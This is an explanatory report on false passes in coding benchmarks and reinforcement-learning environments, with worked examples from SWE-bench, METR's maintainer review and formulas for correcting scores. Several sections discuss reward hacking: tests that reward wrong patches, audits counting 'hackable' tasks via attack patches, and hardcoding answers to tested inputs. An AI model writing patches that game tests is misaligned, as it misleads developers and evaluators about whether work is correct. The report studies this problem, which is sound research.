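# How often incorrect patches pass the tests in coding benchmarks and reinforcement-learning environments

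## How tests decide whether a coding task is solved

A coding benchmark is a collection of programming tasks with a verifier, a program that automatically decides whether a submitted solution is correct. In most coding benchmarks, the verifier is a set of tests that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. AI developers use these benchmarks to compare language models, and they train models on very similar collections called reinforcement-learning environments. Both uses assume that code that passes the tests is correct, which is often true. But tests check a program on a limited number of inputs, and a wrong solution passes if it behaves correctly on those inputs. Such a solution is a false pass. Published estimates of how common false passes are range from under 1% to over 50%, largely because researchers have counted different things. Comparing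 these estimates requires knowing how solutions are graded.

### From issue to verdict

Much of the evidence concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) built it from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. A user there reports a bug or requests a feature in an issue. Someone responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and discarded every pull request for which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

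Each task gives the model the issue text, which averages 195 words, and the codebase as it stood before the fix, which often has hundreds of thousands of lines. A simple script splits the pull request that fixed the issue into two patches, which are files that list the lines to add and remove. The test patch contains the changes to test files, and the gold patch contains all the other changes, which are the human-written reference solution that the project merged. The model has to produce its own patch without access to either of these.

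Only two lists of tests determine whether a task counts as solved. To build them, Jimenez and colleagues ran the relevant test files once without the gold patch and once with it. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are "fail-to-pass" tests, which check whether the issue is fixed. Tests that passed both times are "pass-to-pass" tests, which check that the model's patch didn't break behaviour that already worked. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so in a typical task a single test checks whether the model fixed the problem.

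The grading program restores the old codebase, installs it, applies the test patch and then the model's patch, and runs the test files. If the model's patch does not fit the code, the program tries to repair the patch's formatting, and if that fails, the score is 0. Otherwise, the program checks the log for every test on both lists. The task counts as solved only if all of them passed, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure. There is no partial credit, so a half-finished repair counts the same as a failure to produce any valid patch, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes.

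Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, point out that the grading program runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. A project may have hundreds of other test files. If a model's patch breaks something that only those files check, the benchmark still counts the issue as solved. Wang and colleagues call a patch that passes its tests "plausible", a term from older research on automatic program repair that leaves open whether the patch is correct.

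### The same verdict as score and as reward

Benchmarks report a resolve rate, the share of tasks counted as solved. In the original evaluation of SWE-bench, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of tasks. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the leading system on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset, resolved 78.80%. The two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different task lists, but both measure only how often patches pass the tests.

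Reinforcement learning also uses the test result to train the model. The model makes several attempts, or rollouts, at each task. In each rollout it reads the issue, opens files, runs commands and edits code inside an isolated copy of the project, then submits a patch. The verifier runs the tests and converts the result into a numerical reward, commonly 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the steps in well-rewarded rollouts more likely and those in badly rewarded rollouts less likely. The size of the adjustment can depend on how the other attempts at the same task scored. The updated model attempts more tasks, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times, usually without anyone reading the patches. Rajan (2026) notes in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* that when the tests accept a solution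 that does not solve the problem, the model is rewarded for the wrong behaviour.

Tests can also shape a model without reinforcement learning. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt a large set of repository tasks, kept 3,321 attempts that passed the tests, and trained smaller models to imitate them. This method also trains models to imitate any incorrect patches that pass.

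### The task sets

SWE-bench Verified is the 500-task subset of SWE-bench that most of the studies use. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen the original tasks and, according to Wang and colleagues, remove those whose tests were overly specific or unrelated to the issue. This kind of screening mainly protects correct patches from unfair rejection and does much less to stop wrong patches from passing, so "verified" does not guarantee that the tests are strict. Rajan notes that OpenAI retired the benchmark in February 2026, but researchers can still find many patches to re-examine in its public record of submissions.

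SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench, with 731 public tasks in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. Yu and colleagues report that its solutions average 107 changed lines across four files. Its tests also come from pull requests.

Jain and colleagues built R2E-Gym, a collection of 8,135 training tasks, of which 4,578 come from projects that do not overlap with SWE-bench. They wanted more tasks than human-written issues and pull requests could supply, so they started from commits, the saved changes in a project's history. They automatically generated tests for commits that lacked suitable ones, and a language model wrote the problem descriptions from the code change and the failing tests. R2E-Gym tasks can therefore lack both a human-written issue and a human-written test.

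HumanEval and MBPP are older and much simpler. Each task asks for a short, self-contained Python function, which is checked by a few tests. APPS, which has 10,000 tasks, and CodeContests draw on competitive programming. The model writes a whole program, and the verifier runs it on test inputs and compares what it prints with the expected output. These four benchmarks have no pass-to-pass tests because their tasks don't involve an existing codebase.

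### Why developers' tests make weak graders

A developer who writes a test for a pull request usually has the fix already. The test is meant to show colleagues that the fix works and to fail if somebody later undoes it, and one well-chosen case may be enough for both. A maintainer also reads the code before merging it and can object to things that no test covers. A benchmark uses the tests without the maintainer's review, and applies them to patches that the developer didn't have in mind when writing them.

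Yu and colleagues attribute the problem to grading with tests that were meant to confirm one particular patch, when a grader has to separate every correct patch from every incorrect one. Jimenez and colleagues list among SWE-bench's attractions that a model may solve an issue differently from the original developer. This freedom makes the tasks more realistic, but it also makes grading much harder, because a wider range of attempted fixes can go wrong in more ways.

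A task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, shows how an incorrect patch can pass the tests. SymPy rejects two-dimensional points with imaginary coordinates. A user reported that with automatic evaluation switched off, it also rejected points with integer coordinates. The gold patch corrected the faulty check. A patch from CodeStory, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues examined, skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Points with integer coordinates then worked and the tests passed, but SymPy also accepted imaginary coordinates when evaluation was off. No test in the grading run tried that case. A developer who had repaired the check and never thought of disabling it could easily leave it out.

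Wrong code can pass weak tests for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Sometimes no test runs the relevant lines. Yu and colleagues call this a coverage gap, and it is easy to find because standard tools list which lines ran during a test. In other cases the tests run the lines but would pass even if the lines did the wrong thing, which Yu and colleagues call a semantic blind spot. The tests may not compare the result with an expected value, or they may use only inputs for which right and wrong code give the same result. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and its only test supplies 3 and 5. A version that always returns the second number passes, even though the test compares its output with the right answer and a coverage tool would report 100%.

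### A worked example: django-10973

Django, a Python framework for building websites, has a command that opens `psql`, the command-line program for PostgreSQL databases, with the login details from the site's settings. Django used to pass the password to `psql` through a temporary file. Bowring's *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, a ticket from February 2019, proposed using a newer Python function, `subprocess.run`, to start `psql` with the password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that a program can read. Using this variable, `PGPASSWORD`, would remove the need for the file and make the code simpler and more reliable. The ticket's three-sentence description does not specify what type of value a password may be.

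The gold patch, Django's *Fixed #30173 -- Simplified db.backends.postgresql.client*, does as Bowring proposed. It removes the temporary file, copies the current environment and, if there is a password, adds it to the copy with the line `subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)`. The `str()` converts the password to text. Most passwords are text already, but Django's settings are Python code, so a user whose password is all digits could write `123456` without quotation marks, which Python treats as a number. `subprocess.run` raises an error if an environment variable is a number, so without the conversion the command would crash before `psql` starts.

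The test file that accompanies the fix in Django contains five tests. They replace `subprocess.run` with a stand-in, so `psql` never starts. Three tests supply a password: `somepassword`, `some:password` (to try a colon) and `sésame` (to try an accent). The fourth supplies no password, and the fifth checks the handling of the interrupt key. In the first four, the stand-in records the command line and the value of `PGPASSWORD`. This record is the same whether a patch stores `passwd` or `str(passwd)`.

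Three tests cover the line that stores the password and compare the stored value with the right answer, but none uses an input on which the two versions differ. A sixth test that supplied the number `12345` and required the text `'12345'` in the record would distinguish them. A test that only checked for a crash would not, because the stand-in for `subprocess.run` accepts a number, whereas the real function would have raised an error.

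Yu and colleagues re-tested patches that had passed the benchmark's original tests and found 25 that omitted the conversion. One came from TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, then the top-ranked system. All 25 failed when the researchers added a test with passwords that were not text.

These 25 patches are clear false passes when judged by the behaviour of the gold patch, but the case is much weaker when they are judged by the issue text, which is the only description of the task that a model receives. Yu and colleagues regard the conversion as a real requirement because, they argue, anyone who adopts `subprocess.run` takes on its restrictions. The surrounding code offers some support for this view, since the same function converts the port number with `str()` a few lines earlier, giving a careful programmer a pattern to follow. In the previous version of Django, however, the password went through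 a helper that called `.replace()` on it, which works on text but not on numbers, and the error handling around it caught only encoding problems. A numeric password would therefore apparently have crashed the old command as well. If so, the 25 patches broke nothing that had worked before, and they left in place a fault that Bowring's ticket does not mention and that the gold patch happened to remove.

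## What makes a passing patch incorrect

Whether the 25 Django patches count as correct depends on what a correct patch is required to do. Every count of false passes also depends on that standard, and researchers have used four different ones.

Under the issue standard, a patch is correct if it makes the change requested in the issue and breaks nothing that worked before. Wang and colleagues apply this standard when they judge patches by hand. Under the gold-patch standard, a correct patch behaves the same as the gold patch on every legitimate input, even if the code is different. Under the stronger-test standard, a correct patch passes a better set of tests than the benchmark's own. Under the merge standard, a correct patch is one that a maintainer of the project would accept.

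The stronger-test standard depends on the gold patch, because researchers usually decide what result each new test should expect by checking that the gold patch passes. Yu and colleagues keep only generated tests that the gold patch passes, and Rajan requires each new test to pass on the reference solution and fail on the wrong one. In practice, stronger tests therefore compare a patch with the gold patch on a limited number of inputs.

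### Lessons from automated program repair

The distinction between plausible and correct patches comes from automated program repair, a field that builds tools to fix bugs without a programmer. Many of these tools start with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. They try large numbers of small edits and keep any edit that makes all the tests pass. GenProg, one of the best-known tools, deletes code or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

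Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the published patches of GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. When they ran the patched programs on the original test inputs, most of the patches produced incorrect outputs. Many of the original test scripts had checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops, and had accepted any patch that produced a 0. For libtiff, an image-file library, 73 of the 78 scripts worked this way.

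Qi and colleagues then studied each plausible patch in context to see whether it repaired the bug. They wrote tests that exposed the faults in the incorrect ones.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches that amount to a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed, 105 (95%) were incorrect. Many of these patches addressed the same bugs. Counted by bug, GenProg had passing patches for 18 bugs and correct patches for 2.

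Most plausible patches only removed functionality. Typically, only one test exercised the feature containing the bug, and the tool made that test pass by disabling the feature. In libtiff, the patches for one bug removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. A decade later, CodeStory's patch for SymPy similarly skipped the check on imaginary coordinates. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3, slightly more than GenProg in both cases.

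In this study, the choice of standard made little difference. The patches that Qi and colleagues judged correct were the same ones that behaved like the developers' own. They acknowledge that correctness is sometimes hard to determine or not well defined, but they consider it clear for these bugs. For example, a patch is wrong by any standard if it leaves a compression program unable to decompress ordinary files.

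The same study also shows that tests can catch every known incorrect patch and still accept new ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty scripts, added the tests that had exposed the incorrect patches, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of which passed the improved tests but were still incorrect. GenProg stopped producing patches only after the researchers added two more tests.

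In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used tests withheld from the repair tools to measure the problem. They borrowed the term "overfitting" from machine learning to describe a patch that passes the tests used to build it but fails others. They studied 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six small C assignments in an introductory programming course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the specification, and the researchers produced the other from a reference solution, mostly with an automatic test generator.

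In the main experiment, Smith and colleagues gave GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) all or part of the instructor's tests and withheld the generated ones. Each tool made 62,240 repair attempts. GenProg found a patch that passed the tests it was given in 25.9% of attempts, and TrpAutoRepair did so in 31.1%. For both tools, the median patch passed 75% of the withheld tests, so at least half of the patches failed at least one withheld test.

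The students overfitted too, although they never saw the instructor's tests and learned only how many their program passed. Programmers can evidently fit their code to tests they cannot read, at least if they can keep resubmitting.

The very high error rates of program repair tools should not be applied to language models. Wang and colleagues point out that repair tools search for code that passes the tests they are given, whereas systems evaluated on SWE-bench work from an issue description and cannot see the tests. A system trying to solve the described problem should be less likely to delete the feature that contains it.

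### What maintainers accept

The merge standard comes closest to how software projects judge code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one maintains Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one maintains pytest (a testing tool). These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

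The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they would any contribution, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. They could not run the project's automatic checks, but they knew that the patches had passed tests. METR asked them to overlook the lack of new tests, which favoured the models. For the main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. In a small check that supported this assumption, maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found valid patches for only one issue.

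METR also submitted for review 47 gold patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so that a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. Merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark scores after this adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. Both gaps are percentages of all attempted tasks. Of the patches that passed the tests, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half, even after the adjustment.

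The adjustment is approximate because maintainers may have recognised some gold patches, which were already in their projects. If this made them more lenient, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. The gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the patches and how much from the reviewer.

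#### Style and function

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. "Core functionality" meant the patch did not resolve the issue or contained bugs, and "breaks other code" meant it damaged something unrelated. "Code quality" covered verbose code and departures from the project's conventions. Only rejections for core functionality or for breaking other code are evidence of a false pass. METR's headline gap includes rejections for all of these reasons, and some with no recorded reason, so it cannot be used to estimate how many passing patches malfunction.

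The mix of reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches were approved much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but more of its passing patches also drew objections to their core functionality. Claude Opus 4 had almost the same approval rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer of its patches failed the tests and more fell short only on code quality. GPT-5 had substantially more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models. Two models with the same approval rate can therefore differ a great deal in how often their code works.

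The gold patches are the clearest evidence that "unmergeable" does not mean "incorrect". They all pass the benchmark's tests and meet the gold-patch standard by definition, yet the maintainers declined about a third of them. Dividing by 68% corrects for this on average, but it does not identify which rejected AI patches worked. A maintainer can also approve a patch that is wrong, especially when reading it without running it. Wang and colleagues could not judge CodeStory's SymPy patch just by comparing it with the gold patch. They had to look up the definitions of two other functions to understand the bug.

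METR draws a limited conclusion from its results. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might remove many of the objections to style. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and METR notes that later models might do better.

#### The effect on time horizons

METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. For GPT-5, the horizons were 39 minutes and 2 minutes.

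These differences look much larger than a 24-point gap because success rates fall only gradually as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the success rate can greatly shorten the task length at which it reaches 50%. The estimates are imprecise because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, but considers the data too noisy to show whether horizons grow more slowly under the merge standard.

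### Cases on which the standards disagree

Many disagreements arise when an issue does not mention a particular input or result. The SymPy report did not specify how to handle imaginary coordinates when evaluation was off, but the expected behaviour was clear from the existing code, which rejected them. An unrequested change to this behaviour makes a patch incorrect under the issue standard.

The issue standard doesn't settle whether a patch is correct for one task from Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. A user reported an error when saving a figure with pickle, Python's built-in tool for storing objects in files. Pickle could not store the figure's canvas. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out of the file, so the attribute that held it is empty when the figure is loaded. With the gold patch, the canvas remains accessible after loading, so CodeStory's patch fails the gold-patch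 standard. But the user had asked only for the error to go away, and Wang and colleagues found no requirement that settled whether the canvas had to remain accessible. A stronger test would reject the patch only if the test's author had thought to check the canvas after loading.

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 passing patches that behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one generated test. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51, mostly because the issue did not specify the detail on which the two patches differed.

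Sometimes the gold patch is less suitable than the generated patch. In 2 of the 4 cases that Wang and colleagues judged correct, the difference came from changes in the gold patch that were unrelated to the issue. In another of their examples, SymPy's function for turning mathematical expressions into Python code mishandled tuples, which are fixed sequences of values. A tuple with one element needs a comma, as in `(1,)`, and the function left it out. The gold patch adds a comma before the closing bracket of every tuple, so an empty tuple becomes `(,)`, which is not valid Python. A patch from LearnByInteract, another of the systems they studied, adds the comma only when the tuple contains something. If the gold patch defined correctness, LearnByInteract's patch would be marked down for handling empty tuples properly.

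Stronger tests can also be mistaken. The other 2 patches that Wang and colleagues judged correct had failed tests with invalid inputs, for which the program has no defined behaviour. Yu and colleagues checked their generated tests by hand, found that those for 53 of 500 tasks enforced details specific to the gold patch, and corrected them. Their tests rejected 1,683 of 11,041 passing patches when those tasks were left out, and 2,184 when the corrected tests were included. About 11% of the tasks therefore account for 23% of the rejections, and the accuracy of those rejections depends on how well the researchers corrected the tests.

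The problem can be larger for short functions. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) audited 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed stronger tests and could verify only 47.57% of them as wrong. The stronger tests came from MBPP+, an extension of MBPP in which users have reported incorrect tests and reference solutions.

Tests can also have nothing to do with the issue. Rajan describes two tasks whose tests check only unrelated work that developers had included in the same pull request. A patch that ignores the issue passes these tests, but it is clearly incorrect under the issue standard.

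### The Django password under each standard

All 25 patches without `str()` fail both the gold-patch standard and the stronger-test standard. Failing the second adds little to failing the first, because the gold patch's text output is the only reason for the test that Yu and colleagues added to require text.

The case for calling these patches incorrect is weaker under the issue standard, since they apparently broke nothing that had worked. The restrictions of `subprocess.run` are a good reason to convert the password, but it is hard to read the ticket as requesting that. On balance, these patches belong with the undecided cases.

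The patch could pass or fail the merge standard. METR's maintainers came from projects other than Django, and a Django maintainer might consider a password without quotation marks to be the user's mistake. A maintainer who objected would probably ask for the missing `str()` and then merge the patch. METR's method would count that request as a rejection, although the fix takes a few seconds.

### The standard that a false-pass estimate needs

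An estimate of false passes should use the issue standard, including the condition that the patch must not break existing behaviour. A benchmark score is meant to measure how often a system resolves issues, and the system has only the issue and the codebase to work from. It can't reasonably be expected to reproduce a decision that appears in neither. The gold patch and stronger tests are still the best way to find suspicious patches, because they can reveal a specific input on which a patch behaves differently. Somebody then has to check whether the issue, the documentation or the code's earlier behaviour requires a particular result for that input. This takes time and leaves some patches undecided, so a careful estimate reports them separately. Rajan does this for 35 tasks with an undecided passing patch.

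Using the gold-patch standard instead usually raises the estimate, because it counts differences from the gold patch as errors even when nobody specified the behavior. It can lower the estimate slightly when a patch repeats a mistake in the gold patch. Using stronger tests as the standard raises the estimate where the tests are too strict and lowers it where they miss errors. The merge standard mostly raises the estimate, because it also counts objections to style.

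Counting undecided patches as incorrect can by itself almost triple the estimated share of incorrect patches. Wang and colleagues estimated that 11.0% of the 877 passing patches in their study were incorrect, counting only those that were certainly incorrect. If the 51 undecided patches in their sample were counted as well, the same extrapolation would give about 31%.

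## Four false-pass rates and what each does to a score

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the patches that passed were wrong. This figure leaves out the wrong patches that failed, so it does not show how often the tests catch a wrong patch. Researchers who study false passes report four different rates, and for the same tests, one rate can be high while another is low.

| Quantity | Numerator | Denominator |
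|---|---|---|
| Wrong-acceptance rate (f) | Wrong solutions that pass | All wrong solutions |
| Wrong share of passes (D) | Wrong solutions that pass | All passing solutions |
| Score inflation | Passing solutions minus correct solutions | All solutions |
| Hackable share | Tasks with a known wrong solution that passes | All tasks examined |

The wrong-acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept. The wrong share of passes is the chance that a passing patch is wrong, which matters to anyone about to use one. Score inflation is a difference in percentage points, and it can be negative. The hackable share counts tasks, so a patch that no model would normally write affects it as much as a mistake that every model makes.

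The names do not reliably show which quantity an author means. In statistics, "false positive rate" normally means f, but Zhang uses "FP rate" for D. In samples from an untrained model, 15.30% of the MBPP solutions that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. Zhang also uses "leakiness" for D on a single task and "FP mass" for D among rewarded rollouts. Rajan introduces a hackable share as the rate at which training environments "accept incorrect solutions as correct", which sounds like f.

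### From the true rate to the score

A benchmark score also depends on c, the share of submitted patches that are correct, and s, the share of correct patches that pass the tests. Suppose a model submits 1,000 patches, with c = 60% and s = 95%, and 30% of the wrong patches pass. Then 570 of the 600 correct patches pass, as do 120 of the 400 wrong ones. The score is 69%, which is 9 points higher than the share of patches that are correct, and 120 of the 690 passing patches (17%) are wrong.

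The same steps with letters give the pass rate P, the wrong share of passes and the inflation:

P = sc + f(1 − c)

D = f(1 − c) / P

P − c = f(1 − c) − (1 − s)c

Subtracting c from the first line gives the last line, so inflation is the share of solutions that are wrong and pass, minus the share that are correct and fail. With s at 95% and f at 30%, the results for four models are as follows.

| Correct solutions (c) | Pass rate (P) | Wrong share of passes (D) | Inflation |
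|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.5% | 74% | +26.5 points |
| 60% | 69% | 17% | +9 points |
| 80% | 82% | 7% | +2 points |
| 90% | 88.5% | 3% | −1.5 points |

The tests are equally strict in every row, so D falls from 74% to 3% only because a stronger model submits fewer wrong patches. A tool that seldom produces a correct patch will have a high D even with fairly good tests, which helps explain why Qi and colleagues found that 95% of GenProg's passing patches were wrong. A value of D measured on one model therefore can't be applied to another.

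Inflation reaches zero when c is about 86%, because the tests then wrongly reject as many patches as they wrongly accept. The overall score is then correct, but 5% of the passing patches are still wrong.

Weak tests also shrink the differences between models' scores. The formula for P can be rearranged as f + (s − f)c, so each extra point of true ability adds only s − f points to the score, or 0.65 here. The models that are right 60% and 80% of the time score 13 points apart, and a model that is never right scores 30%. The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if f and s are the same for every model. For example, a model that is right 58% of the time, but whose wrong patches pass half the time, would score 76%, higher than the model that is right 60% of the time.

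### Why the wrong-acceptance rate changes with the model

The table holds f at 30% for every model, but f depends on the wrong solutions as well as on the tests. A program that crashes on every input fails almost any test, while a program that mishandles only empty lists passes unless a test includes an empty list. If stronger models' wrong solutions more often fail on only a few inputs, f rises as models improve.

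There is evidence of this for short functions. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) collected many solutions to each HumanEval and MBPP task from models of different strengths. It then ran the solutions that passed the original tests on the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Weaker models had a higher D, the share of passing solutions that are false positives. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the solutions that Stroebl et al. released and found that the "false positive rate" rises with a model's strength. On HumanEval it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and ranking 17 models by this rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

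Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two results measure different rates. The share of wrong solutions that pass (f) rises with model strength, while the share of passing solutions that are wrong (D) falls. Both can be true because a stronger model produces fewer wrong solutions. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct solution. With Iyengar's two values of f, about 12% of the weak model's passing solutions would be wrong, against about 3% of the strong model's, even though the strong model's wrong solutions pass 20 times as often.

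Weaker models get a higher D from the arithmetic alone, even when their incorrect solutions pass the tests no more often than stronger models' do, and Iyengar's figures indicate that weaker models' incorrect solutions pass less often. This also weakens an explanation in the earlier paper, where Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models write fragile solutions that exploit gaps in the tests, perhaps because they understand the tasks less well.

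f can also change with the mix of tasks a model fails, even when the tests stay the same. Suppose the tests for half of a benchmark's tasks accept 10% of wrong patches and those for the other half accept 50%. A weak model that fails equally often on both halves has an f of 30%. A better model that solves every task in the first half has an f of 50%, because all its wrong patches are in the second half. If it solved every task in the second half instead, its f would be 10%.

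Researchers can adjust some verifiers to compensate. Iyengar examined 19 reward models (AI models that score answers) on mathematics problems. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of them accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the pass mark so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, the pattern disappeared. Tests that return only pass or fail have no pass mark to adjust, so researchers need to measure f again for each new model.

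### Correcting a score for errors in the tests

If f and s are known, the true rate follows from the score. Subtracting f from both sides of P = f + (s − f)c and dividing by s − f gives:

c = (P − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for AI models that grade other models' answers. For a score of 69%, the formula gives (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 60%.

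In practice f and s are estimates, and the correction is very sensitive to them. Suppose a researcher examines 50 wrong patches and finds that 15 pass. The estimate of f is 30%, but with so few patches the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 43%. The next table shows the formula's results at both ends of that interval, with s kept at 95%.

| Reported score | True rate if f is 17% | True rate if f is 30% | True rate if f is 43% |
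|---|---|---|---|
| 36.5% | 25% | 10% | −12.5% |
| 69% | 67% | 60% | 50% |
| 82% | 83% | 80% | 75% |

The negative value is impossible, and it arises because the score is below the assumed f, which even a model that was never right would score. For small errors, overestimating f by one point lowers the corrected rate by (1 − c)/(s − f) points, and overestimating s by one point lowers it by c/(s − f) points. Errors in f therefore matter most for weak models, while errors in s matter most for strong ones. At a score of 82%, raising s from 90% to 100% lowers the corrected rate from 87% to 74%. Both effects grow as s − f shrinks, and when wrong patches pass as often as correct ones, the score contains no information about c.

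If the three estimates come from independent samples, their uncertainties combine approximately as follows:

Var(c) ≈ [Var(P) + (1 − c)²Var(f) + c²Var(s)] / (s − f)²

Researchers outside coding have run into these limits. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI recommendation systems, one of the two error rates for a film catalogue was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected values were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled examples in each of two experimental conditions, and the corrected difference between the conditions could have been anything from −14.6 to +19.7 points. A sound way to report such uncertainty is to draw P, s and f many times from their plausible ranges and recalculate c each time, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does for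 a classifier's counts.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one estimate of f to correct several models' scores requires the grader's error rates to be the same for all of them. Iyengar's results suggest that the error rates of coding tests differ between models.

Auditing the passing patches to estimate D is another way to find c. The share of all patches that are correct and pass is both P(1 − D) and sc, so c = P(1 − D)/s. In the example, 69% × 83% is 57%, and dividing by 0.95 gives 60% again. If s is unknown, c is still at least 57%, because s can't exceed 100%. To find this minimum, auditors don't have to judge the patches that failed, but they do have to repeat the audit for each model, because D changes with c.

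### What the hackable share measures

A task counts as hackable once someone has found a wrong solution that passes its tests, so the share of hackable tasks depends on how hard people have looked. If each attack on a task independently has a chance h of producing such a solution, the chance that at least one of k attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − h)^k. If h is 5% for every task, a researcher who tries one attack per task would call about 5% of the tasks hackable. With the same tests, ten attacks per task would raise this to about 40%, and 50 attacks to about 92%.

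Rajan's count for SWE-bench Verified rose from 9 to 14 of 49 tasks after two more rounds of attacks. Rajan therefore treats the result as a minimum and notes that it does not measure whether a deployed model would write such patches. An attacker with enough freedom could hack nearly any task by writing a program that returns the right answers for the tested inputs and wrong ones for all others.

The other three rates can't be calculated from the hackable share alone. If every task in a benchmark has one wrong patch that would pass, but no model ever submits it, the hackable share is 100% while f, D and the inflation from false passes are all zero. A low hackable share can also go with a high wrong-acceptance rate, f. If 10 of 100 tasks accept any patch and the other 90 have perfect tests, the hackable share is 10%. In that case f is also 10% if wrong patches are spread evenly over the tasks,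 but it is 50% if half of all wrong patches are for those 10 tasks.

Rajan also records the fraction of attack patches that pass on each task. This resembles a wrong-acceptance rate, but the patches come from a model that was trying to get past the tests. An ordinary model's mistakes could pass much less often, or more often if they look more like correct code.

### Sampling until something passes

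False passes have a different effect when a system can try again. A common way to improve a model's results is to have it generate solutions until one passes the tests, then submit that one. Stroebl and colleagues showed, in a paper first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, that false passes limit what this method can achieve.

Take a single task on which each attempt has a chance p of being correct and passing and a chance q of being wrong and passing. Any other attempt fails, and the system tries again. The chance that attempt k is the first to pass and is also correct is (1 − p − q)^(k − 1) × p. Adding this up over N attempts gives the accuracy:

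A = [p / (p + q)] × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

The second bracket is the chance that at least one attempt passes. It approaches 1 as N grows, so accuracy approaches p/(p + q) but never exceeds it. If p is 10% and q is 5%, the limit is 67%. After 20 attempts, the system has a passing solution 96% of the time and a correct one 64% of the time. If the tests never accepted a wrong solution, it would have a correct one 88% of the time.

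Rejecting correct solutions makes this worse. If no wrong solution can pass, false rejections only increase the number of attempts needed, as Stroebl and colleagues note. But if some can, each false rejection gives a wrong solution another chance to pass first. If the tests in the example rejected half of the correct solutions they now accept, p would fall to 5% and the limit to 50%.

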